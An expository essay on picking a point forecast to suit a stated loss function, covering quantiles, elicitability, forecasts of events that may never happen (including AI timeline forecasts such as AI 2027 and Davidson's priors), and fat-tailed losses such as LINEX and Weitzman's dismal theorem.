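# Choosing a point forecast under a stated loss when the distribution is unknown or changing

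## Why a point forecast needs a loss function

A point forecast is a single number or date given for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, next month's sales or the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasting theorists mostly prefer a full set of probabilities. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shares that preference but accepts that decisions, reporting rules and tradition keep single numbers in demand. A shop, for example, has to order a definite quantity of stock, however unsure its manager is about how much customers will buy.

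Choosing the number takes two ingredients. One is a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities that the forecaster assigns to the possible values of the quantity. The other is a loss function, a rule L(x, y) that gives the cost of forecasting x when the outcome turns out to be y. With both in hand, the forecaster can take any candidate x, work out its cost under each possible outcome, and average those costs using the probabilities as weights. The average is the expected loss of x:

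E[L(x, Y)] = sum over all y of P(Y = y) × L(x, y)

The expected loss of a forecast x is the sum of its losses over the possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability (for a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum). The best point forecast, also called the Bayes act, is the x with the lowest expected loss.

A distribution alone does not determine which point forecast to make. Two people can agree on every probability and still be right to forecast different numbers, because the same error can mean a different loss for each of them. Likewise, someone who sees a point forecast without knowing the loss function learns little about what the forecaster believes.

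### Three losses and their best forecasts

Under squared loss, a forecast x of an outcome y has a loss of (x − y)². The expected loss is the variance of Y plus (x − m)², where m is the mean of the predictive distribution. The variance doesn't depend on x, so the expected loss is smallest when x = m. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a few extreme outcomes can shift the forecast a long way towards them.

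Absolute loss is |x − y|, where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. Raising x by a small step h increases the error by h for every outcome below x and reduces it by h for every outcome above, so the step lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above x. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the median, the value with half of the probability on each side. Moving outcomes farther from the median on the same side does not change the best forecast.

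Pinball loss keeps the straight lines but gives them different slopes: a per unit when the forecast exceeds the outcome, b per unit when it falls short. Write F(x) for the probability that the outcome is at or below x. Raising the forecast by h now adds an expected cost of a × h × F(x) and saves b × h × (1 − F(x)). The two balance when

F(x) = b/(a + b)

The best forecast under pinball loss is the quantile at level b/(a + b), which is the value that the outcome falls at or below with that probability. When a and b are equal, this is the median. Only the ratio of a to b matters, which helps because people can often say that running short is four times as bad as having some left over, even if they can't put a price on either.

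A clinic thaws vaccine doses each morning and throws away whatever remains at night. Its manager expects 10 patients with probability 0.2, 20 with probability 0.2, 30 with probability 0.3, 40 with probability 0.2 and, on a surge day, 80 with probability 0.1. A wasted dose costs 1 and a patient turned away costs 4, so a = 1, b = 4 and the level is 4/5. The chance of 30 patients or fewer is 0.7 and the chance of 40 or fewer is 0.9, so the 80% quantile is 40. Thawing 40 doses has an expected cost of 29, compared with 34 for 30 doses and 49 for 80. The mean of the distribution is 31 and the median is 30, and a manager who used either would turn away too many people. If waste instead cost twice as much as shortage, the level would be 1/3 and the right number would be 20.

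Now suppose that a surge day brings 200 patients instead of 80. The mean rises from 31 to 43, while the median and the 80% quantile stay the same. This stability is an advantage of quantiles when the far tail is hard to estimate. However, the expected cost of thawing 40 doses rises from 29 to 77 and the forecast does not change, because pinball loss assigns the same cost to the hundredth patient turned away as to the first. If the clinic's cost per patient turned away is not constant, pinball loss is the wrong loss function for it.

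### When the best-informed forecaster loses

In practice, people often ask for a forecast first and pick an error measure afterwards. Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly this can go wrong. In it, three forecasters predict a volatile asset value, Y = Z², each day for 100,000 days. Z is normally distributed with mean zero, and its variance each day is 0.20 times the previous day's Z², plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. The statistician knows this rule and the current variance, and forecasts the day's true mean, which equals that variance. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

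Gneiting scored them with four common measures: squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the absolute error divided by the outcome), and relative error (the absolute error divided by the forecast). Lower scores are better. The last row belongs to a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and is also told in advance which measure will apply.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
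|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician has by far the lowest squared error. She forecasts the mean, which the derivation above shows is best for that loss. But the forecaster who always predicts 0.05 has a lower absolute error than she does (0.96 versus 0.97), and the one who always predicts 5 has a lower relative error (0.87 versus 0.97).

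Her knowledge is correct, but her forecast was too high on roughly two days in three because the square of a normal variable has a very lopsided distribution. It has many small values and a few large ones, and its median is only 0.455 times its mean. Mr. Bayes multiplies the same variance by 0.455, which lowers the absolute error to 0.86. For relative error he multiplies it by 2.366, because dividing by the forecast limits the penalty for forecasting too high to at most 1.

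Absolute percentage error is the odd case because some outcomes here are very close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous scores. Forecasting almost zero every day keeps the error near 1, so Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 and scores thousands of times better than the other forecasters. That number is useless as a description of the asset, and the fault lies with whoever chose the measure. Gneiting cites two surveys of businesses in which 52% of respondents (1995) and 44% (2007) used absolute percentage error.

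*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal in a less contrived setting than one with constant forecasts and squared normals. The paper simulates 10,000 products, each of which fails after three random stages. Two forecasters know how long the first two stages lasted. One has the right distribution for the last stage, which averages one month, and the other, a pessimist, wrongly believes that it averages half a month. When both report means and are scored by absolute error, the pessimist has the lower error, 0.706 against 0.729. When both report medians, the forecaster with the right distribution has the lower error, 0.686 against 0.754.

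The true median of the last stage is about 0.69 months. The correct mean, 1 month, is 0.31 above the median, and the pessimist's mistaken mean, 0.5 months, is only 0.19 below it. The pessimist's underestimate partly offset the error of using the mean instead of the median.

### Stating the loss, or naming the target

Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then evaluating it with "some" score is not meaningful. He proposes that the person who wants the forecast either disclose the loss function beforehand, or ask for a particular feature of the predictive distribution, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then score the forecast with a loss that suits that feature.

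Whether to specify a loss or only a feature of the distribution depends on what the person knows about costs. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, say that a decision-maker who knows what mistakes cost should use those costs as the loss, while someone who only wants to rank forecasters can at most name a feature. In either case, they want the loss fixed before anyone looks at the data, since otherwise whoever does the ranking can choose the loss that makes their preferred forecaster win.

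Sometimes nobody can write down the costs of errors, but people have firm views about particular ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes such a case at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which asked its meteorologists to forecast the daily maximum temperature but had no policy on which point of the distribution to report. A team there worked backwards from two judgments about the public. The first was that five errors of 1°C were better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. The second was that an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, because an error of 8°C already does most of the damage to the bureau's reputation.

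Absolute error fails the first test because it averages 1 for the five small misses and only 0.8 for the single larger one. Squared error fails the second, 40.5 against 40. The team settled on Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, here 3°C, and linearly beyond it. Huber loss passes both tests, and the forecast that minimizes it lies between the median and the mean. Two comparisons cannot determine a unique loss function, but they were enough to rule out absolute and squared error, the two that most people would have chosen.

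A loss function shapes forecasts even when it is chosen for convenience, whether the forecaster is a person or a model trained on data. Many AI weather models train on squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* describes how this penalizes a model twice for predicting a storm in slightly the wrong place, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, so training pushes the model towards unrealistically smooth maps.

 

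The simplest case in that 2025 paper has a single variable with variance 1 and a forecast whose correlation with it is ρ. If the forecast has standard deviation s, its expected squared error is s² − 2ρs + 1, which is smallest at s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the best forecast therefore has a standard deviation only 60% as large as the weather's. A user who wants forecasts with realistic storms is in effect using a loss function other than squared error.

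Meteorologists often score rainfall forecasts with SEEPS, one of a family of "equitable" scores that give every constant forecast the same expected score under the local long-run climate. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that the best forecast under SEEPS depends on the local climate as well as on the forecaster's probabilities for the day. Given identical probabilities, the best forecast can be much wetter in a dry place than in a wet one, which few users of a rain forecast would want.

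### What a score can and cannot reward

A loss function is consistent for a feature of the distribution if reporting that feature minimises the expected loss, whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected loss. A feature is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it. Under mild conditions, the mean is elicitable through squared loss and the quantiles through pinball loss, though other losses are also strictly consistent for each.

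Consistency guarantees that the correct report has the lowest expected loss. But when two forecasters are both wrong, their ranking may depend on which consistent loss the judge picked, as Fissler and Ziegel note.

Some features are not elicitable, and the variance is the easiest example. If one report minimises expected loss under each of two distributions, it also minimises expected loss under any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions. An elicitable feature that takes the same value in two distributions must therefore keep that value in any mixture of them. The variance fails this condition, since it is zero for a quantity that is certainly 0 and for one that is certainly 10, but if a fair coin decides between 0 and 10, the variance is 25.

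The mode, the single most likely value, is a harder case and a more important one, because people naturally ask what is most likely to happen. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* gave the mode alongside the mean and the median. When outcomes fall into separate categories, a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one makes the most probable category the best forecast. This loss doesn't work for a continuous quantity, because every exact value has probability zero and so every forecast has an expected loss of 1.

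Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss is strictly consistent for the mode, even if the forecaster may assume a smooth density with only one peak. Their argument starts from two densities that are almost flat over the same interval, one with a barely visible peak at x₁ and the other with a barely visible peak at x₂. Under a strictly consistent loss, x₁ would have the lower expected loss for the first density and x₂ for the second. As the peaks flatten, both densities converge to the same uniform distribution, under which the two forecasts must therefore have equal expected loss. Repeating this argument over many intervals shows that the loss must be the same for x₁ and x₂ at almost every outcome, so a forecaster cannot lower the expected loss by finding the mode.

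The problem is limited in practice. A judge can count a forecast as right if it lands within some distance c of the outcome, and Gneiting shows that the best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. For small c, that point is close to the mode. But someone has to choose c, and the choice can change the best forecast, so a request for the "most likely" value needs a loss function, like any other request for a point forecast.

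### An unknown distribution and a changing one

All of these calculations assume that the forecaster already has a predictive distribution. Gneiting's statistician knew the rule that generated the asset value, including its coefficients, and each day's variance. Real forecasters can lack this knowledge in two ways, which need different remedies.

The distribution may be unknown. A forecaster who knew the form of the rule, but not the numbers 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, could estimate them from past prices, and a longer record would generally improve the estimates. If the record is short, or there is no agreed form for the rule, several quite different distributions may fit the record, each with its own best forecast.

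The distribution may also change between the data and the outcome. A process is stationary if its joint probabilities do not change when the clock is shifted, so that any given run of values is as probable in one decade as in another. The simulated asset can be stationary even though its variance changes every day, because the rule linking one day's variance to the next stays the same. If the 0.75 in that rule suddenly fell to 0.25, the old prices would reflect a rule that no longer applied, and collecting more of them would make the forecaster more confident in the wrong number.

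## Naming a date for an event that may never happen

Even a forecaster who knows the predictive distribution exactly can have trouble naming a date, because some events never happen. A firm may never go bankrupt, and a dormant volcano may never erupt again. The outcome is either a number of years or "never". "Never" comes after every date, so it can count towards a median or any other quantile, but including it in an average makes the average infinite.

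People often say that they have "a two-year timeline" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything). A timeline is a predictive distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, so "two years" has to be some feature of that distribution. Most speakers probably mean the median. Some may mean the average over only those cases in which AGI arrives, which can be years away from the median. The mean over all cases is not finite for anyone who gives "never" even a small probability.

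### A worked case

Suppose that an event has a 20% chance of never happening, and that otherwise the wait for it is exponential with a mean of 10 years. (In an exponential wait, the chance of arrival in the next month stays the same however long one has already waited.) The probability that the event has arrived by year t is

F(t) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

The 0.8 is the chance that the event ever happens, and the bracketed term is the chance that an exponentially distributed wait ends within t years. F(t) rises towards 0.8 without reaching it.

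The median is the t at which F(t) = 0.5, which is 9.8 years, and the 10% quantile is 1.3 years. Among the cases in which the event happens, the mean wait is 10 years. The mean over all cases is infinite, because it equals the probability that the event has not yet happened, added up over all future time, and that probability never drops below 0.2. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the event never happens would make the mean infinite.

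Changing the chance of "never" while leaving the exponential part alone gives these results, in years:

| Chance of "never" | 10% quantile | Median | Mean if the event arrives | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 10 | infinite |
| 40% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 10 | infinite |
| 50% | 2.2 | never | 10 | infinite |

People who disagree about whether the event will ever happen can still nearly agree on the 10% quantile, while their medians may be decades apart.

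The mode is the least useful feature here. The density is highest at zero, so the most likely moment is now, and it will still be "now" next year if nothing has happened by then. The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. With single years, "never" is the most likely outcome, at 20% compared with 7.6% for the first year, but with decades, the first decade is the most likely outcome, at 51%.

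### From the cost of errors to a date

Suppose the probabilities above describe when, if ever, a new law will pass, and a firm has to decide when to start paying for a compliance team. If the firm names too late a date, each year that the law is in force without a team costs a. If it names too early a date, each year that the team sits idle before the law passes costs b. This is pinball loss, so the best date is the quantile at level b/(a + b).

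If an idle year costs a ninth as much as an uncovered one, the firm should start the team in 1.3 years. If the two cost the same, it should start in 9.8 years. If an idle year costs twice as much, it should start in 17.9 years, and if three times as much, in 27.7. At four times as much, the level is 0.8, which F(t) never reaches, so the best forecast is "never" and the firm should not plan to hire a team.

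The law may never pass, in which case the team sits idle forever, so every date has an infinite expected loss. The quantile still makes sense because its derivation only compares neighbouring dates. Starting a year later saves b if the law never passes, a finite amount the firm can weigh against the extra risk of having no team when the law passes.

Even this comparison fails to select a date under squared loss. Naming a date one year later lowers the loss by 199 if it reduces the error from 100 years to 99, and by 1,999 if it reduces the error from 1,000 years to 999. If the event never happens, the reduction in loss has no limit, so it outweighs any finite increase in loss from being late in the other cases. Every date is therefore worse than the one a year later, whether the chance of "never" is 20% or one in a million.

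### Changing the question to get an answer

The usual fix is to condition on the event happening, which here gives a mean of 10 years, whether the chance of "never" is 1% or 99%. This is right for a sweepstake that refunds everyone if the event never happens, because the date on a ticket doesn't affect the loss in that case. The firm can't ignore that case, because its loss from an early date is largest if the law never passes.

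Another repair is to cap the loss at a planning horizon of H years by treating every later arrival, and "never", as an arrival at H. Squared loss then has a best forecast:

0.2 × H + 8 × (1 − e^(−H/10))

The first term comes from the cases in which the event never happens, and the second from those in which it does. A horizon of 30 years gives a forecast of 13.6 years, 50 gives 17.9 and 100 gives 28.0. Beyond the first few decades, every five years added to the horizon add about one year to the forecast, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of horizon. The median is 9.8 years in all three cases. Under pinball loss, the horizon matters only when the quantile would otherwise fall beyond it. The forecast is then H, even if it would have been "never" without a horizon.

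Capping the date at H years changes the question to how much of the next H years will pass before the event. This makes sense if the decision sets H, as when a lease has 30 years left. If H is just a round number, squared loss is a bad choice.

Huber loss, which Australia's weather forecasters chose for temperatures, needs no horizon because it grows only linearly once the error passes a threshold. In the worked case, the best forecast is 10.0 years with a threshold of three years and 11.4 years with a threshold of ten. The forecaster has to accept that the hundredth year of error adds no more to the loss than the eleventh.

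Some decisions don't need a date. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation doesn't depend on Ord's median of 2038, or on whether transformative AI arrives very late or never.

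The probability that an event happens by a fixed year and the year by which it has a fixed probability of happening both come from the same probability curve, but people don't answer the two questions consistently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the choice of question had a huge effect on the answers.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

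AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI is close to fully automating coding in early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, follows within about a year. Many readers took the title as a forecast.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, his median had moved later, but nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely single year (the mode) or close to it. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of work.

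The group's numerical forecasts were much less definite. In AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's median date for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" was 2027 under one model, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Under another, it was 2028, with an interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected to the growth rates the forecast assumed after 2028. A forecaster from the project replied that changing them would barely affect the mode or median, but agreed that the distribution should have a long tail.

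In December 2025 the group released a new model, and several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding under the old forecast. It then compared this with the new model's dates, the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

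*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, distinguishes the modal year, the median arrival date, and the date the model returns when every parameter is set to its median. The Independent, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old modal year with a new date of the third kind. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. In addition, the model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, and the newspapers presented the results as Kokotajlo's view.

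Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change than the seven years between the scenario's date for superintelligence, 2027, and the new date of 2034. For this comparison, the authors track AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half.

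The newspapers had the direction right, and the authors conceded that they had not reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one of them wrote that the group had contacted each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that there was anything wrong with its article. (The group's medians have since moved earlier again, by about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

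A forecaster's median can move later simply because time passes without the event, even if the original distribution stays the same. In the worked case, the median starts 9.8 years away, with a 20% chance that the event never happens. If five years pass without the event, that chance rises to 29% and the median is 12.2 years from then. After 13.9 years of waiting, the median becomes "never". AI Futures Project, by contrast, attributes more of the change in its forecast to improvements in the model than to new evidence.

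Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 to argue against naming any single year. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely year fell within the current US presidential term, but the most likely term was the next one (35%, against 28% for the current one), so the mode depends on the units, as in the worked case. Ord also thinks that most people who hear "four years" understand something like three to five, and start complaining once the date has passed.

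In a comment on Ord's essay, a reader called it a little disingenuous to build a scenario on the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that using the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about using it. The first condition is a good one and would rule out "now" in the worked case. *AI 2027* did worse on the second, because a title is too short to explain which feature of a distribution its year represents.

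### Why median inputs need not give the median output

A model that computes a date from several parameters can be run once with every parameter set to its median. If only one parameter is uncertain, and raising it always makes the date later, the result is the median date. If more than one is uncertain, the result usually differs from the median date.

Suppose a project has two consecutive stages, whose durations are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years. Each stage has a median of 6.9 years, so a model run with every input at its median gives a total of 13.9 years. The true median of the total is 16.8 years, because a stage can overrun its median by decades but can't beat it by more than 6.9 years. With five stages, the run gives 34.7 years and the true median is 46.7. The error can also go the other way. If the two stages are instead alternative routes to the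 same goal, and only one has to finish, the run gives 6.9 years and the true median is 3.5.

Modes combine even less well. The most likely length of each of the five stages is zero, but the most likely total length is 40 years. Anyone who writes a scenario by choosing the most likely next step faces a version of this problem. Lifland told AXRP that if a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is 52%.

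The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of them governs whether AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter alone can move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049, and a single run with median inputs does not show this sensitivity.

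To find the median output, the forecaster has to draw all the parameters at random from their distributions, run the model, and repeat this many times. The forecaster then sorts the runs by date, putting those that never reach the milestone last, and takes the middle one. This way, runs without a date still count towards the median.

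## Averaging over a distribution that had to be guessed

A forecaster who draws a model's parameters at random and sorts the resulting dates is already averaging over distributions, because each set of parameters gives its own. The Bayesian method extends this to any doubt about the distribution. The forecaster lists the candidate distributions, gives each a probability (its weight), and averages them into a single predictive distribution. The best forecast is the one with the lowest expected loss under that average. When data arrive, the weights change according to Bayes' rule, which Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, applies to competing models:

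new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data under that candidate

Suppose a forecaster believes a wait is exponential but can't tell whether its mean is 5 years or 50, and gives each a weight of one half. The two candidates have medians of 3.5 and 34.7 years. The averaged distribution has a median of 9.0 years, far below 19.1, the average of the two medians. Under squared loss the forecaster could average the two best forecasts, because the mean of a mixture is the average of the means. Under most other losses the forecaster has to average the distributions first and then find the best forecast for the result.

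If ten years then pass without the event, the weight on the shorter mean falls to 14%, because such a long wait was unlikely under that mean. The median remaining wait rises to 27 years.

### Coherence and its limits

The classic argument for acting on a single distribution, even a partly invented one, is that doing anything else is incoherent. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as betting prices. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a law passes by 2030, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They have spent $1.10 and will get back $1 either way. De Finetti showed that prices rule out such guaranteed losses only if they obey the rules of probability.

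In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage argued from choices instead of bets. One of his axioms is that a person who would prefer an option if they knew a law would pass, and also if they knew it would fail, should prefer it without knowing which will happen. Anyone whose choices satisfy all the axioms acts as if they had one probability distribution and one scale for valuing outcomes, and chose the option with the highest expected value on that scale.

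These arguments don't determine the probabilities. In the example above, a forecaster who starts with a weight of 90% on the shorter mean gets a median of 4.0 years, and one who starts with 10% gets 29.4 years. Both forecasters are coherent. Ten comparable waits that averaged five years would nearly eliminate the difference, because they are over a million times more probable under the shorter mean than under the longer one. ("Comparable" here includes exchangeability, the judgment that the order of the observations carries no information.) But for something that has never happened, the only observation may be that it hasn't happened yet, and then the forecast depends mostly on the starting weights.

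### A first success after n failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect from a record of this kind. Assume that every year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first year all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying such terms for m years in a row cancels all but the first numerator and the last denominator:

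P(wait exceeds m further years) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there have been n = 70 failures, one for each year without AGI. The chance of waiting more than m further years is 71/(71 + m). It falls to 90% at about 8 years, the 10% quantile, and to one half at 71 years, the median. Success is certain to come eventually, with no allowance this time for "never", but very small values of p remain plausible enough to make the mean wait infinite.

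Pinball loss gives a simple answer here. With a and b again the yearly costs of naming too late and too early a date, the best forecast is

(n + 1) × b/a

years from now. Each further year of failure adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves two years later. It is 2097 for someone forecasting in 2026, and would be 2117 for someone still waiting in 2036.

### Semi-informative priors for AGI

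*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this too high. Laplace's starting assumption implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance of doing so within ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

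His remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, from common sense and from the history of comparable projects. In the version he mostly uses, the formula becomes

P(wait exceeds m further trials) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Choosing N = 300 has the same effect as adding 298 failures to the record, so a low probability of AGI no longer has to come entirely from the years in which nobody built it.

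Davidson favours values from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He is guided partly by a list of 11 scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years, and partly by the rate at which mathematicians resolve notable conjectures, about 1 in 170 per year. The conjectures have the best data of his four reference classes, but he considers them the least relevant. He calls all of the arguments fairly weak.

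The table shows his probabilities for 2036, as seen from 2020, and the waits that the same formula gives after 70 failures.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | 10% quantile, years from 2026 | Median, years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 8 | 71 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 19 | 169 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 41 | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 119 | 1,069 |

Under Laplace's rule, counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability for 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because failures that were already expected provide little information.

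The unit of a trial makes more difference. Davidson gets about 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years before 2036 contain many trials. The computing figure is also higher because he gives half the weight to a recent start date, on the view that earlier machines were too small for their failures to count.

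Davidson averages over these versions. He starts with a weight of 30% on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, then updates on the failures up to 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18% by 2036, and from 5% to 35% by 2100. For a planner who needs the 10% quantile, the date falls before 2036 at the high end, between 2036 and 2100 in the central case, and after 2100 at the low end. Davidson acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

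An obvious objection to Davidson's framework is that no research project has a constant chance of success each year. Davidson compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. That model gives a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after a few decades the two agree to within a factor of about two, provided that both start with the same chance of success in the first century. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain also has to allow for the possibility that there is only one.

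A larger problem is that Davidson's framework leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. He intended its output as a starting point to update on that evidence. Forecasters who use that evidence get far earlier dates, such as Kokotajlo's median of 2030.

### When the loss outgrows the tail

Unlike pinball loss, some losses make the best forecast depend heavily on how far the tail extends. An engineer forecasting the peak of a flood may think that falling three metres short is much more than three times as bad as falling one metre short. LINEX loss, which is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other, expresses this:

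L(x, y) = e^(c(y − x)) − c(y − x) − 1

The constant c > 0 sets how steeply the loss rises as the flood exceeds the forecast. With c = 2 per metre, the loss is 4.4 for a flood one metre above the forecast and 396 for a flood three metres above it. For floods one and three metres below the forecast, the losses are 1.1 and 5.0.

The expected loss is lowest when the average of e^(c(Y − x)) equals 1. Solving for x gives

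x = (1/c) × log E[e^(cY)]

which *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) credits to Zellner in 1986. If Y is normal with mean m and variance σ², this simplifies to

x = m + cσ²/2

If a flood's peak has a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the best forecast is 6 metres. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the best forecast is 9 metres. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the safety margin from 1 metre to 4, whereas under pinball loss the margin would only double.

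The engineer rarely knows the variance, however. With n measurements and no other information about the mean or variance, the usual Bayesian calculation averages over all possible values of both and produces Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It looks much like a normal distribution, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. The loss grows exponentially, which is faster than the tails shrink, so every forecast has an infinite expected loss. Comparing neighbouring forecasts doesn't help, because the higher one is always better by an infinite amount.

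The expected loss is infinite however large the sample, but the quantiles are finite. The 90% quantile lies 1.68 sample standard deviations above the sample mean with five measurements and 1.33 with thirty, and it approaches 1.28 as the sample grows.

Cressie requires that the expected loss exist before it is used, but someone relying on software may not notice when it doesn't. When the formula for x has no exact solution, *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* recommends averaging over random draws from the distribution. A finite number of draws always has a finite average, so a program given a Student's t distribution would still return a forecast despite the missing expected loss, and that forecast would tend to climb as the user added draws.

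### The dismal theorem

John Geweke identified the same fragility in economics in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, is a standard way to value consumption. Unless risk aversion is fairly mild, the harm it assigns to falling consumption has no limit as consumption approaches zero, and grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. Expected utility is finite if that logarithm is normal with a known variance, but it is minus infinity if people have to learn the variance from data.

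Martin Weitzman applied this to climate change in his "dismal theorem". Past data contain little information about extreme warming, so the distribution of its effects has a fat tail. In the theorem's limiting case, society would give up all its output to avoid the risk.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), pointing out that with this kind of utility, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. A limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity, as Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011) also note in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty*.

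Nordhaus also argues that climate scientists know more than a handful of measurements would tell them. They can also use physics and ice cores, and from the ice cores he infers that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Cutting off the distribution at that temperature makes the expected loss finite.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already conceded that a cutoff would remove the infinity, but objected that the answer would then depend on the cutoff. The LINEX formula shows how strong this dependence is. Suppose the distribution is a Student's t with four degrees of freedom, centred on 0 with a scale of 1, and c = 1. If the forecaster rules out values above 20, the best forecast is 7.8. A cutoff of 50 gives 33.0, and a cutoff of 100 gives 79.5. The chance of exceeding even the lowest of these cutoffs is about 1 in 54,000, so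 five measurements can't help in choosing between them. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the best forecast would be 0.5.

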